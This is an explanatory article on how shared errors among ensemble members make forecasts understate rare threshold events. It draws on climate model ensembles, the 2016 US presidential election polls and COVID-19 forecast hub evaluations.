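# Forecasting rare threshold events from ensembles of models that share biases

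## How an ensemble gives a probability, and what a shared error does to it

Ensemble forecasting means making several forecasts of the same quantity and reading them together. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. Members can come from different models, from repeated runs of one model with slightly different starting points, or from people. Weather services, climate scientists, epidemiologists and election analysts all use ensembles, as do researchers who put one question to several AI models. The average of the members is usually closer to the truth than a typical member is. The distance between the members, called the spread and usually given as a standard deviation, gives some idea of how wrong that average may be.

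Many decisions based on ensemble forecasts depend on whether a threshold event will happen. A threshold event occurs when a quantity passes a critical value, for example when a river tops its levee, a candidate passes half the vote, or an ocean current weakens past the point of recovery. The forecaster estimates the event's probability as the fraction of ensemble members that cross the threshold. If two of twenty members cross, the estimate is 10%, and if none do, the event looks very unlikely.

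That inference is sound only if the members' errors are roughly independent. Often they are not, because the members share data, textbooks or computer code. When most members err in the same direction, they share a bias, and their agreement is weak evidence. Twenty members may then provide about as much information as two, and the estimated probability of a rare crossing can be too low by a factor of ten or more.

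### Counting members and fitting a curve

The simpler way to get a probability is to count, dividing the number of members that cross the threshold by the total number of members. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an ensemble of 51 members, so counting can only give coarse probabilities of 0, about 2%, about 4% and so on. Even if every member were drawn independently from the true distribution, an event with a 1% chance would get a probability of zero about 60% of the time.

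The alternative is to fit a probability distribution to the members and use the area beyond the threshold as the probability. *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) tests two common versions on temperature and wind speed. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) puts a small curve around each member and takes a weighted sum of the curves. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) fits one curve, whose centre and width depend on the members. Both versions give a probability for any threshold, even one far from every member. For such a threshold, the probability depends almost entirely on the tail shape the forecaster chose, since there are no members nearby to check it against.

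AI weather models need so little compute that very large ensembles are now possible. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) describes an ensemble of 7,424 members, enough to resolve probabilities near 0.01% by counting the members in which an event occurs. The members come from only 29 trained models, each run 256 times, so the paper compares the spread between models with the spread among runs of one model. More runs give a more precise estimate of what those 29 models predict, but they don't reduce an error that all 29 share.

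### The part of an error that averaging leaves in place

Let $y$ be the true value, and write the forecast of member $i$ as

$$x_i = y + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own. Averaging $N$ members gives $y + b$ plus the average of the $e_i$. The members' own errors point in different directions and largely cancel, so the variance that they contribute falls as $1/N$. The shared error sits in every term of the sum and comes out of the average exactly as it went in. A median or a trimmed mean does no better, because adding the same amount to every member adds that amount to the result.

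Now let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one member's total error and $r$ the fraction of it that comes from $b$. With independent own errors, $r$ is also the correlation between the errors of any two members. The error of the average then has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

whereas $N$ independent members would give $\sigma^2/N$. Asking how many independent members would do as well as the actual ones yields the effective number of members:

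$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

For 20 members and $r = 0.5$, the effective number is $20/10.5$, or about 1.9. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at $r = 0.5$ an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most two independent members. At $r = 0.1$, 20 members are equivalent to about seven independent members, and the limit is ten.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number has an upper limit. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, asked how much one more correlated expert adds and answered "usually very little".

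Models' errors can have a large shared part even when the correlation between them is small. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a paper on choosing language models for an ensemble, writes each model's error as $\sqrt{r}$ times a common factor plus $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the model's own noise. Here $r$ is the correlation between two models' errors, and the common factor and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. At $r = 0.25$ the common factor has a weight of 0.5, so averaging any number of models still leaves at least half of a single model's typical error.

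Climate models are roughly in this situation. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, averaged growing subsets of 22 models and compared the results with observed present-day temperatures. The typical local error fell quickly up to about five models, barely changed after ten, and would have remained at about half its starting value even with infinitely many. By the formula above, that limit implies an $r$ of about 0.25 and a maximum of about four effective models. The largest errors shrank least, which is consistent with many models misrepresenting the same processes.

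*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports a more extreme test, in which 15 language models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions (questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up). Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into the model's overall bias, an error shared by all of the model's answers to the same question, and a remainder. The question-level error made up about 91% of the variance, so thirty answers from one model carried as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74–79%.

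Their split also shows that the formula leaves out constant bias. The correlation $r$ measures how errors vary together from question to question, so a bias that is the same on every question does not affect it. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main data, all 15 models overestimated on average, and pooling them did not shrink that bias. An ensemble with a low $r$ can therefore still be centred in the wrong place.

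The effective number also applies to votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5, even when all ten agreed. Three leading models from three different companies were far more accurate, but their remaining errors correlated at 0.56, which gave them an effective number of 1.4. According to the paper, an effective number describes the variance of an average and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It can also mislead when a few judges share a blind spot, because the average correlation across all the judges can fall while the majority's decisions get worse.

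*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that a US ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts improved on a simple baseline by 34%, and calculates that 28 unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have improved on it by 97%. The 97% looks too high. It seems to come from dividing a typical model's absolute error by 28, but the absolute error of such an ensemble falls only with the square root of the number of models, which would give about 84%. That is still far above 34%, and the paper acknowledges that bias, as well as correlation, explains some of the gap.

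### Where the truth lies among the members

The effective number measures how precise the average is, but estimating a threshold probability requires knowing how far the truth may lie from the centre of the ensemble. Climate scientists have interpreted the relation between the truth and the ensemble in two ways, and the choice between them greatly affects the probability.

On the "truth plus error" reading, the members scatter around the truth, like repeated measurements of a table's length. The average of $N$ members approaches the truth as $N$ grows, and its standard error is the spread divided by $\sqrt{N}$. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) states this premise as the "perfect ensemble assumption" that the mean of all the models one could build equals the true future climate. On the "exchangeable" reading, the truth is one more draw from the distribution that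 produced the members. It can lie anywhere a member might, and adding members does not bring it closer to the ensemble's centre.

Suppose an ensemble has 20 members with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1 above their mean. If the members scatter independently around the truth, the mean has a standard error of 0.22, so the threshold is 4.5 standard errors away and the chance that the truth exceeds it is about four in a million. If the truth is instead another draw from the same distribution as the members, the same ensemble gives a chance of about 16%.

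Annan (2010), in the blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, calls the truth-centred reading "theoretically implausible and observationally refuted". He argues for exchangeability from how people build models. Their choices reflect their uncertainty about the climate, and if that uncertainty is about as large as their actual errors, the truth falls in some ordinary place within the ensemble's range. The argument is good, but its condition is demanding and fails if all the builders are unknowingly wrong about the same thing.

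Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, find neither reading satisfactory for this reason. The truth-centred reading implies that adding models can pin down the future climate to any precision. The exchangeable reading treats the Earth as another computer model, and leaves out whatever all the models lack. Following earlier work, they let the truth scatter around the centre more widely than the members do, by a factor $\kappa$ of at least 1. A value of 1 recovers the exchangeable reading, and the earlier work suggested 1.2 for surface temperature. There are no data on the future to fit $\kappa$ to, so it has to be chosen in advance by judgement. Multiplying the spread also makes the allowance for shared error small where the models agree closely, even though a shared error may be why they agree.

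### What a shared error does to a rare crossing

Suppose the exchangeable reading is right except that an unknown shared error, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shifts the whole ensemble. The members have a spread of 1, and the truth would scatter by the same amount without this error. Variances add, so the truth scatters around the ensemble's centre with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1}$, or 1.41, and $\kappa$ in the notation above is 1.41. The table assumes normal distributions throughout. Its last column adds a known offset of 1 towards safety, which puts the members' centre 1 unit too far from the threshold.

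| Threshold above the centre | Spread alone | With the unknown shared error | With the offset as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 24% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

The unknown shared error multiplies the probability by 1.5 at the nearest threshold, by 6 at 2.5, and by almost 30 at 3.5. The factor grows because the normal curve falls off faster and faster with distance, so a modest change in its width makes little difference near the centre and a huge one far out. The rarer the event, the more its probability depends on the width of the error distribution, and the spread of the members leaves out the part of that width that comes from the shared error. An event with a probability of 1 in 160 based on the spread alone has a probability of 1 in 7 with the offset.

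The smaller allowance of 1.2 would raise the probability at 2.5 standard deviations from 0.6% to 1.9%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has in effect used a larger allowance. For warming over this century, its 2013 assessment called the range holding the middle 90% of model results only "likely", which means a probability of 66–100% on the scale in the IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change* (2013). If the probability is 66%, the true standard deviation is about 1.7 times the models' own. According to a London School of Economics note on climate model inadequacy, such downgrades are expert judgements tied to a fixed vocabulary, which has no step between 66% and 90%. The note's warning to insurers is that the top of a "likely" range is far from a worst case, since the chance of exceeding it is one in six at best.

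Shared errors can also make a probability too high. One way is an offset towards danger. In the example, the members would have to err towards the threshold by slightly more than 1 before the 0.6% at 2.5 became an overestimate, because the offset must first make up for the extra width. The other way needs no offset. When the centre of the ensemble already lies beyond the threshold, extra width lowers the probability of a crossing: with the centre 1 unit past it, from 84% to 76%. An unknown shared error thus moves every probability towards 50%, and ignoring it makes favourites look too safe and long shots too remote. (Extremizing, a correction that some forecasters apply to averaged opinions, moves the probability the opposite way, on the assumption that each person holds only part of the evidence.)

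*Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model* (Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, 2008) shows errors in both directions. It reports how often 18 climate models put a season's temperature in the coldest third of the observed range for 1971–1990. The correct frequency is one third everywhere, by construction. For June to August, the models' frequency was statistically compatible with one third on only 16% of the globe. It was above 0.7 in many parts of the northern hemisphere and below 0.1 off the western coasts of South America and southern Africa. Cold water wells up off those coasts, a process that Knutti and colleagues list among those the models are too coarse to resolve. The models share a warm bias there, so they underestimate how often cold seasons occur.

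### When no member crosses

When an event is rare, usually no ensemble member crosses the threshold, and it is easy to conclude too much from that. If each member crosses independently with probability $p$, the probability that all 30 members stay below the threshold is $(1-p)^{30}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 10%. Zero crossings in 30 independent members therefore rule out only probabilities above about 10%, at the usual 95% level. With 8 effective members, the bound is about 31%.

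Eight is a realistic number. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 climate models over 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloud cover and temperature, and found that the models were equivalent to about 7.5 or 9 independent ones, depending on the method. They had first subtracted the error pattern that all the models shared. When they left it in, one of the two methods gave between three and four. With so few models, zero crossings would be compatible with a probability above 50%, so the count would be nearly useless.

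These bounds are rough because the effective number applies to an average, and a count of extreme cases can behave differently. *Wave Extremes in the North East Atlantic from Ensemble Forecasts* (2013) found that, in forecasts ten days ahead, the highest percentiles tended to be uncorrelated between members even where the ensemble as a whole was weakly correlated. For waves, then, a count of extremes may hold more information than the formula suggests. The climate models' temperature errors showed the opposite pattern, as the largest were the most persistent. A forecaster would have to measure the dependence in the tail itself, but there is seldom enough data to do that for a rare event.

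The bound also applies only to $p$, the chance that a member built like these ones crosses the threshold, not to the chance that the real world does. If the crossing depends on a process that every member leaves out, $p$ can be zero while the real probability is substantial. In that case, ten thousand more members would push the bound on $p$ close to zero without improving the estimate of the real probability.

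### A shifted centre, too little spread, a missing mechanism

An ensemble can understate a crossing through three distinct faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A shifted centre means that the members are on average too high or too low. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes can reveal this error, but subtracting its average corrects new forecasts only if the error stays the same in new conditions. Palmer and colleagues tested this with the Lorenz equations, a standard toy model of chaotic flow in which the system switches between two regimes. They made a faulty copy that represented one regime well and the other badly, removed its average error, and then gave both versions the same push. The corrected copy still responded too weakly and in the wrong direction. Many threshold events are switches between regimes, so a correction learned on one side of the threshold is least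 reliable for forecasting the event itself.

An ensemble with too little spread may have its centre in the right place, but its members are too close together. One cause, according to Knutti and colleagues, is that each climate centre submits its best model, so the collection is a set of best guesses and nobody has tried to cover the range of what is possible. Conversation between members can also reduce spread. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let language models read and revise each other's answers over three rounds, the dispersion within a team fell by 93% while the question-level error stayed the same. When spread is too small, outcomes usually fall outside the members' range too often, and widening the distribution until it fits the record corrects this. Such a correction can help a great deal in seasonal forecasting. Palmer and colleagues compared nine randomly perturbed runs of one model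 with a nine-member mix of several models in 180 cases. At first the mix was significantly better in 24 cases and the single model in 3. After a statistical adjustment of the single model's signal and spread, the single model was better in 112 and the mix in 2. This comparison overstates the benefit of the adjustment, which was fitted and tested on the same years and was not applied to the mix.

A missing mechanism is the worst of the three because the record may contain no trace of it until the threshold is close. Skill-weighting, which gives more weight to members that reproduced past observations well, cannot correct for a process that every member lacks. Widening the distribution can give the outcome some probability, but the members provide no basis for deciding how much to widen it. Knutti and colleagues observe that going beyond the ensemble's range requires someone to judge the likelihood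 of outcomes that no model has simulated.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters check probabilities mainly by calibration and the Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.084 for a crowd of human forecasters and 0.161 for the best language model it tested, equivalent to giving about 71% and 60% to events that then happened. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a baseline that always states the event's historical frequency, so anything above zero beats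 the baseline.

Neither check has much power for rare events. At the threshold of 2.5, the spread alone gave 0.6% and the wider distribution gave 3.9%. If 3.9% is right, a forecaster who says 3.9% can expect a Brier score of 0.037 over many such events, and one who says 0.6% can expect 0.038. Understating the probability by a factor of six therefore worsens the expected score by only about 3%. Calibration would eventually separate the two forecasters, because about four crossings would happen in a hundred comparable cases and the second forecaster would expect fewer than one. A hundred cases accumulate within a few months for daily rainfall, but there is only one case for the collapse of an ocean circulation.

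## State polls in the 2016 US presidential election

Before the November 2016 US presidential election, every major forecaster expected Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump. They worked from nearly the same polls, yet their final probabilities of a Clinton win ranged from 71% to over 99%. Most of that gap came from how much each forecaster thought polls in different states could err in the same direction.

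In US presidential elections, almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site founded by Nate Silver, gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85%, and HuffPost's *It's Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016) gave her 98.2%. The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, had given her 98–99% for some time, but Wang's *Final Projections 2016* (2016) gave her 93% after he raised one assumed value.

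Every poll-based model's best guess was that Clinton would win 323 electoral votes, according to *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, a post-mortem on Votamatic by the forecaster Drew Linzer. Linzer himself had given her about an 88% chance of winning.

Trump won by 306 to 232. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, had a committee review the polls. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, report that he took Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. With those three states Clinton would have had 278 electoral votes. By FiveThirtyEight's averages, she fell short of her polls by 4 points in Michigan, 5 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Wisconsin. (Points here are percentage points of the lead, unless stated otherwise.)

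### Three states missing together

On the map that gave Clinton 323 electoral votes, Trump had 215 and needed 55 more to win. The two largest close states, Florida and Pennsylvania, had 49 between them, so he had to win at least three states where he trailed in the polls.

Suppose the favourite leads by 4 points in each of three states, and the error in each state's polling average has a standard deviation of 4 points. The underdog then has a 16% chance of winning any one state. If the errors are independent, his chance of winning all three is 0.16³, or about 0.4%.

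If three quarters of the error variance is common to the three states, each state's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points and a separate part with a standard deviation of 2. For any given value of the shared part, the states are independent, so we can multiply their three probabilities and then average the product over the possible values of the shared part. The underdog's chance of winning all three is 6.5%, about 16 times the chance if the errors were independent, even though the leads and the uncertainty in each state are unchanged.

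| Errors in the three states | Underdog wins all three | Favourite wins all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.4% | 60% |
| Three quarters of the variance shared | 6.5% | 73% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 84% |

Correlated errors most help the candidate who needs to win several states at once, who is not always the underdog. On the pre-election map that candidate was Trump. Once he had Florida and North Carolina, however, Clinton needed all three of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and the last column shows that her chances were then better with correlated errors than with independent ones.

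### One number in the Princeton forecast

Wang's method makes the role of the shared error unusually easy to see. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, Wang (2016) explains that he took the median poll in each state with its standard error and combined the states as if their errors were independent. He then calculated how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to make the election a toss-up. This distance, which he called the Meta-Margin, was 2.2 points in the final forecast.

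That left only the chance of a shared error larger than 2.2 points in Trump's favour. Wang assumed a typical size $\sigma$ for the error and used a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with fat tails. Clinton's probability of winning is the area under that curve to the left of $2.2/\sigma$. Wang published the 93% in this table, and the same formula gives the other rows.

| Assumed size of the shared error (points) | Clinton's probability |
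| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 96% |
| 1.1 | 93% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 69% |

A month after the election, Princeton Election Consortium (2016) put FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty at about 4 points and its own at less than 1, although their estimates of Clinton's lead were very similar. With an uncertainty of 4 points, Wang's formula gives Clinton a 69% chance of winning, close to FiveThirtyEight's 71%. The match is partly circular if Wang inferred the 4 points from FiveThirtyEight's probability. But Silver, too, named correlated polling errors as the most important reason his model gave Trump a better chance than others did. His model also allowed for undecided and third-party voters, who made up about 12% of the electorate in the final national polls, compared with 3% in 2012.

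Wang had reasons for a small number. Over the previous six presidential elections, his Meta-Margin had missed by 0.6 points on average, and winners had tended to beat it. He also argued that its movement over time revealed the correlated error among states. This argument doesn't work for a constant bias, which causes no movement. If every poll from July to November is 3 points too favourable to Clinton, the Meta-Margin is 3 points wrong the whole time.

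In a Princeton Election Consortium post looking ahead to 2020, Wang wrote that his setting for the assumed error had been a mistake, and that 2 points would have given Clinton a 68% chance of winning. That figure looks too low, because he gave her final lead as 1.1 points, which was the error he had originally assumed. With the published lead of 2.2 points, the formula gives 82%. Assuming an error of 2 points would therefore have closed only about half the gap between his forecast and FiveThirtyEight's.

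### How large shared polling errors usually are

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the election results. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error (root mean square) was 3.5 percentage points in a candidate's share of the two-party vote, about twice what most published margins of error imply, because those margins cover only the chance error from random sampling.

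Presidential polls did better than the other polls. Their typical error was 2.5 points of vote share, while sampling alone would produce 2.0. The usual 95% intervals contained the result 88% of the time for presidential polls and 73% of the time for Senate polls.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used a model to separate the bias shared by all polls of a race, which may drift over time, from the noise in each poll. The average size of the shared bias was 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for president. When they ran the model on simulated polls with no bias, it returned about 0.2 points, so the method itself accounts for little of these estimates. The figures are errors in one candidate's vote share. The corresponding error in the lead is twice as large, or about 2.4 points for president.

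If the biases are roughly normally distributed, they account for about a third of the error variance in presidential polls and about half of the error variance in Senate polls. The formula for the effective number of members then implies that polls of a state's presidential race, however many there are, are equivalent to at most about three independent polls.

The study measures the bias shared by polls of one race, but an Electoral College forecast also depends on how much of the bias in Wisconsin's polls is shared by Michigan's, which the study doesn't estimate. Its closest evidence is a comparison of different races in the same state, where the biases had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. Evidence that errors extend across the country has to come from national polls. Silver reports that averages of national polls in the final week had missed by about 2 points in elections since 1972, more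 than sampling error alone would explain.

### Why the polls missed in the same direction

Kennedy and colleagues found the most evidence for causes that affected many pollsters at once. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania chose a candidate in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. A poll taken earlier could not have measured this, however well designed. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), which extends the Shirani-Mehr model to 2016, likewise attributes a sizeable part of that year's unusually large bias to undecided voters.

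The other main cause was that many state pollsters didn't adjust for having too many college graduates in their samples. Graduates answer surveys more readily than other people, and in 2016 they leaned towards Clinton. Some Trump voters also revealed their choice only after the election, but other tests for "shy" Trump supporters found no evidence of them. The committee thought turnout probably contributed to the error, but didn't have the data to settle it. It thought ballot order had a minor effect, perhaps a third of a percentage point.

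These causes limit how much skill-weighting could help. According to HuffPost's *Pollsters And Forecasters Had A Rough Night*, no poll ever showed Trump winning Wisconsin, so no weighted average of those polls could have shown it either. Linzer reran his model without the two firms that had supplied 29% of his polls, which is close to the opposite of skill-weighting, and the results barely changed.

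Past polling errors had not consistently favored one party, so forecasters had no usual bias to subtract. Kennedy and colleagues describe the direction of the error in any given election as equivalent to a coin flip, and note that polls in 2000 and 2012 had underestimated the Democrats.

Evidence other than polls might have helped more. HuffPost noted in its post-mortem that several early forecasts by political scientists, some based on economic growth and how long a party had held the White House, had indicated a Trump win or a very close race. HuffPost had deliberately left such information out. Linzer had included it, and it put Clinton at only 35% in May, but by the autumn the polls had outweighed it.

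### Putting the shared error into the simulation

Forecasters can account for shared polling errors by simulating the election many times with errors that are correlated across states. They first measure how far the final polling averages missed in past elections and how much of the miss states had in common. Each simulation then draws one national error that applies to every state, further errors for regions or demographic groups, and a separate error for each state. A candidate's probability of winning is the fraction of simulations in which she wins at least 270 electoral votes. The shared errors average zero because nobody knows the direction of the next miss, so they widen the range of likely outcomes without changing the best guess. This is why FiveThirtyEight could predict the same map as everyone else and still give Trump a 29% chance.

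Forecasters disagree about how much detail a model of the shared polling error needs. Wang thought after the election that one uniform national error, if large enough, is sufficient for estimating the probability of winning. FiveThirtyEight also simulated regional and demographic errors, and the 2016 results give some support for doing so. The national polls had Clinton ahead by 3.2 points and she won the popular vote by 2.1, so they missed by about one point. But she did worse than her polls across the Midwest and better than them in the District of Columbia and 11 states, including California, a pattern that a uniform error fits badly. FiveThirtyEight's model, which included regional errors, had given Trump a more than 10% chance of winning the presidency while losing the popular vote.

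More recent models divide polling error into more parts. *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) examines a model of the 2016 polls with correlated states and separate terms for several sources of polling bias, including the difference between polls of registered and likely voters. Two of the model's components explain most of the remaining uncertainty.

### The 2020 and 2024 elections

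The Economist's forecast for 2020 included shared error terms of this kind. On the eve of the election it gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning and a range of 259 to 415 electoral votes, and he won with 306. The polls were again badly off, and Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, class both 2016 and 2020 as historic misses. The forecast's range included the result, but Biden's win in the lower half of that range is weak evidence that the 97% was right.

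An undated snapshot of the Princeton tracker from the 2024 campaign had Kamala Harris at 265 electoral votes, with a range of 239 to 292, and 0.3 points short of a toss-up. She won 226, which was below the range. If the range covered one standard deviation, like the one Wang published in 2016, about one result in three should fall outside it. The race was too close to test the remedy of assuming a larger error. With a lead of 0.3 points, Wang's 2016 formula gives Trump a 70% chance of winning at an assumed error of 0.5 points and 53% at 4 points, whereas in 2016 the same change lowered Clinton's chance from 99% to 69%.

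Trump did better than the centre of these forecasts in all three elections. If the direction of each error were a coin flip, three misses on the same side would happen one time in four, so this doesn't prove a lasting bias, but it does make it less safe to assume that the average error is zero.

### How much one result can settle

One election does not establish either Silver's claim that the 2016 outcome validated important features of his approach or the view in Quanta Magazine (2016) that it made a mockery of the forecast modelers. Trump's victory was about 16 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under HuffPost's, which is a good reason to prefer FiveThirtyEight's of the two. But it was only about twice as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the New York Times forecast, and the result cannot show that 29% was a better forecast than 20% or 40%. On this single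 event, FiveThirtyEight's Brier score is 0.50 and HuffPost's is 0.96, while an uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than both.

The size of the polling error is more informative than who won. In comments under Wang (2016), in *Politics & Polls #20*, Wang put the shared error at about 4 points in one place and 3.4 in another. His formula gives a shared error of at least 3.4 points in Trump's favour a probability of about 1% when the assumed size of the shared error is 0.8 points, and 23% when it is 4 points. This is strong evidence against the 0.8-point setting, although it is only one observation.

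The remedy depends on a short record of elections. Wang based his estimate of 0.6 points on six, and even if those were a fair sample, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would extend to 2.2 times the estimate. Using the eleven elections from 1972 to 2012 would lower that limit to 1.7 times. Polling has changed over those decades, so the oldest errors may be a poor guide to the next one, but leaving them out makes the sample smaller.

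## COVID-19 forecasts at the start and peak of waves

The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test skill-weighting directly, because forecasters had a new result every week in every US state, compared with one every four years for a presidential election. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In April 2020 the Hub began collecting forecasts from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. Each week the teams forecast reported deaths for the next four weeks, and from July 2020 they also forecast reported cases. The Hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC published.

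### The median forecast and its record on deaths

Teams submitted quantiles, 23 for deaths and seven for cases. The 97.5% quantile, for example, is the number that deaths have a 97.5% chance of not exceeding. The Hub at first averaged the teams' values at each quantile level. In July 2020 it switched to the median, because a few very wrong forecasts could ruin an average. In February 2021, for instance, Ohio's data included a large spike of deaths from earlier weeks, and forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude.

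Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared forecasts of deaths from 28 models over 79 weeks. Their main measure was the weighted interval score, which adds the width of a forecast's intervals to a penalty for outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better. They divided each model's score by that of a baseline that projects last week's number forward, with a spread based on past weekly changes. The ensemble scored 0.61 and the best single model 0.63. Of the 26 models other than the ensemble and the baseline, only 17 beat the baseline.

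The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the best individual model, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be. Every model was the most accurate for some places and weeks, and many ranked near the bottom for others. The ensemble ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, although it made the best forecast less often than any individual model. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes.

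The median can miss a surge that only a few models predict. Suppose 18 of 20 models forecast 100 cases and two forecast 200, each with a standard deviation of 10. Pooling the 20 distributions gives a 10% chance of more than 150 cases. Taking the median at each quantile level reproduces the majority's forecast, which puts that chance below one in a million. Similarly, two models or fewer accurately predicted the growth in COVID-19 cases at the start of each new wave.

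### Case forecasts during rapid change

Even for deaths, the models did worse when trends were steep. In the state-level waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the models generally forecast too few deaths as deaths rose and too many as they fell. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes but were very wide.

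Cases were harder to forecast. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams for the country, its states and its counties. They classified each state's weeks as rising, peak, falling or low, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. A week counted as rising when that number was above 1 with 90% probability, and as falling when it was below 1 with the same probability.

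For nearly all teams, 95% intervals were most reliable in the low phase between waves. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, they contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals contained fewer than half. In September 2021 the Hub dropped case forecasts beyond one week from its main ensemble because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, cases in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

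Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 97.5% quantile one time in 40. Teams generally forecast too few cases in growth phases, so if nearly all the outcomes outside their 95% intervals were above them, outcomes exceeded that quantile about half the time, or 20 times as often as they should have. Some of this excess comes from choosing the weeks afterwards, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be too low too often in weeks selected because cases were rising. But selection can't explain all of it, because across all phases combined, only one team's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of the outcomes at every geographic scale.

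Only seven of 22 teams beat the no-change baseline at state level, and 11 did nationally. The baseline outscored most teams in rising and falling phases, even though it cannot predict a change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's wider intervals. The Hub's ensemble beat the baseline in every phase, but it too was overconfident.

Forecasters elsewhere had similar trouble. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons. In Australia, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, the ensemble tended to undershoot at the start of waves and overshoot at their peaks. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that, while hospital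 admissions were climbing and peaking in late 2022, only one model in the CDC's influenza forecasting project had 95% intervals that contained more than 80% of the outcomes. That model's name suggests that it relied on human judgement.

### Why the models missed together

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* found that the errors of the Hub's case models had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.60. When the paper sorted the models into four groups, the average correlation within groups was 0.91. By the formula for the effective number of members, a correlation of 0.60 makes any number of models equivalent to at most 1.7 independent ones.

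One reason is that the teams worked from much the same data. The Hub scored all teams against case and death counts compiled at Johns Hopkins University, and encouraged them to fit their death models to those counts. Of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, seven used hospital data and seven used data on people's movements. Only three assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

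Those counts also reached every team late. People get tested days after they are infected, and their results take more time to appear in the counts, so a new wave was already under way before the models had any data on it. Later revisions to the counts seem to have mattered less. When Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks with revised data, their results hardly changed.

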